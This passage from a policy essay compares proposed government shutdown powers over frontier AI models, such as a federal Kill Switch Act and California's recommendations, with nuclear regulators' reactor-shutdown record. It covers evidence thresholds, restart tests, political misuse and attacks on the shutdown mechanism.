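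Outside evaluators would supply much of the evidence. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent danger, even if they had noticed the problem earlier. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That is weaker than the Millstone arrangement, in which the outside engineers reported to the NRC and the company at the same time. Critics also objected to an AI company proposing how many people must be at risk before the government may intervene. Anthropic called its policies "sensible". Its experience in June gave it some reason to want a high threshold, but it also has an obvious commercial interest in one.

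California's recommendations come closest to the rules on evidence. The state would set standards, require independent testing during training, development and use, and make developers show that they can shut a model down. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. But Johnson reported that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to act. FirstEnergy kept offering to do a little more without ever refusing, and a developer could use the same tactic to keep its model running.

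Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argued that Congress should act rather than leave this to a state, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. A single federal standard would be better if Congress passed a good one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends. If that fails, California may have the best chance of testing these ideas, since so many leading developers are based there.

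The most surprising gap is the lack of restart tests, since much of the NRC's influence came from deciding when reactors could reopen. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary could verify that a model was off, but the developer would not know what it had to prove to turn it back on.

### Political misuse and attacks on the switch

Some critics worry more about officials who could punish AI companies than about the companies themselves. Londono (2026) argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected speech. In one recent case, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful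 AI Models?*.

Requiring the regulator to give written reasons and apply the same test to similar models would make a punitive order easier to recognise, but a president could still dismiss an official who refused to sign one. The courts would therefore be more important for an AI regulator than they were for the NRC when its commissioners had firmer protection from dismissal.

Public alarm could also lead to needless shutdowns. Klaassen and Frazier cited a poll, taken after the AI incidents of summer 2026, in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. A regulator might find it easier to stop a model than to explain publicly why it was still running. There is little sign of this problem in the NRC's record, since the agency was more often too slow to act, but it regulated a small number of plants whose owners it knew well.

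People who fear misuse of the shutdown power tend to want a high threshold of evidence, but a high threshold could easily lead to another delayed shutdown like the one at Davis-Besse. One compromise is to make the threshold depend on how long the stop lasts. Adequate evidence would allow a stop of up to 14 days. To extend it, the regulator would have to show a federal judge that its evidence met the written trigger and that it had treated similar models alike. The developer would still have to pass the restart test before running the model again.

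The Peach Bottom order would almost certainly have survived that review, and the Davis-Besse draft probably would have too. The June directive would have lapsed on 26 June unless the Commerce Department had shown a judge its evidence. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and two weeks offline could still badly damage a small developer. But the compromise would let a regulator act quickly on a serious doubt without letting it keep a model offline indefinitely on the same evidence.

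Attackers might also misuse a shutdown system, a fear reflected in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). If hospitals and banks come to rely on a few models, someone who forged an order or bribed an employee could disrupt all of them at once. OpenAI's central halt system cuts off a model's output if the halt system itself fails. This is a good way to contain a dangerous research model, but on a public service it would let an attacker stop the model by crashing the halt system.

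The NRC avoids much of this danger because it has no switch of its own and relies on the operator to shut down the reactor. An AI regulator could likewise send its order to named people at the developer, who would confirm it through a second channel before acting. That might take several minutes, too long in a very fast attack, so developers would still need their own automatic controls. The Kill Switch Act follows the NRC's model by making the developer maintain the switch. It also directs the secretary to consider moving essential operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

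Developers would need to practise these shutdown procedures. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that it is easier to authorise a shutdown in law than to know whether anyone has tested the procedure. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September 2026.
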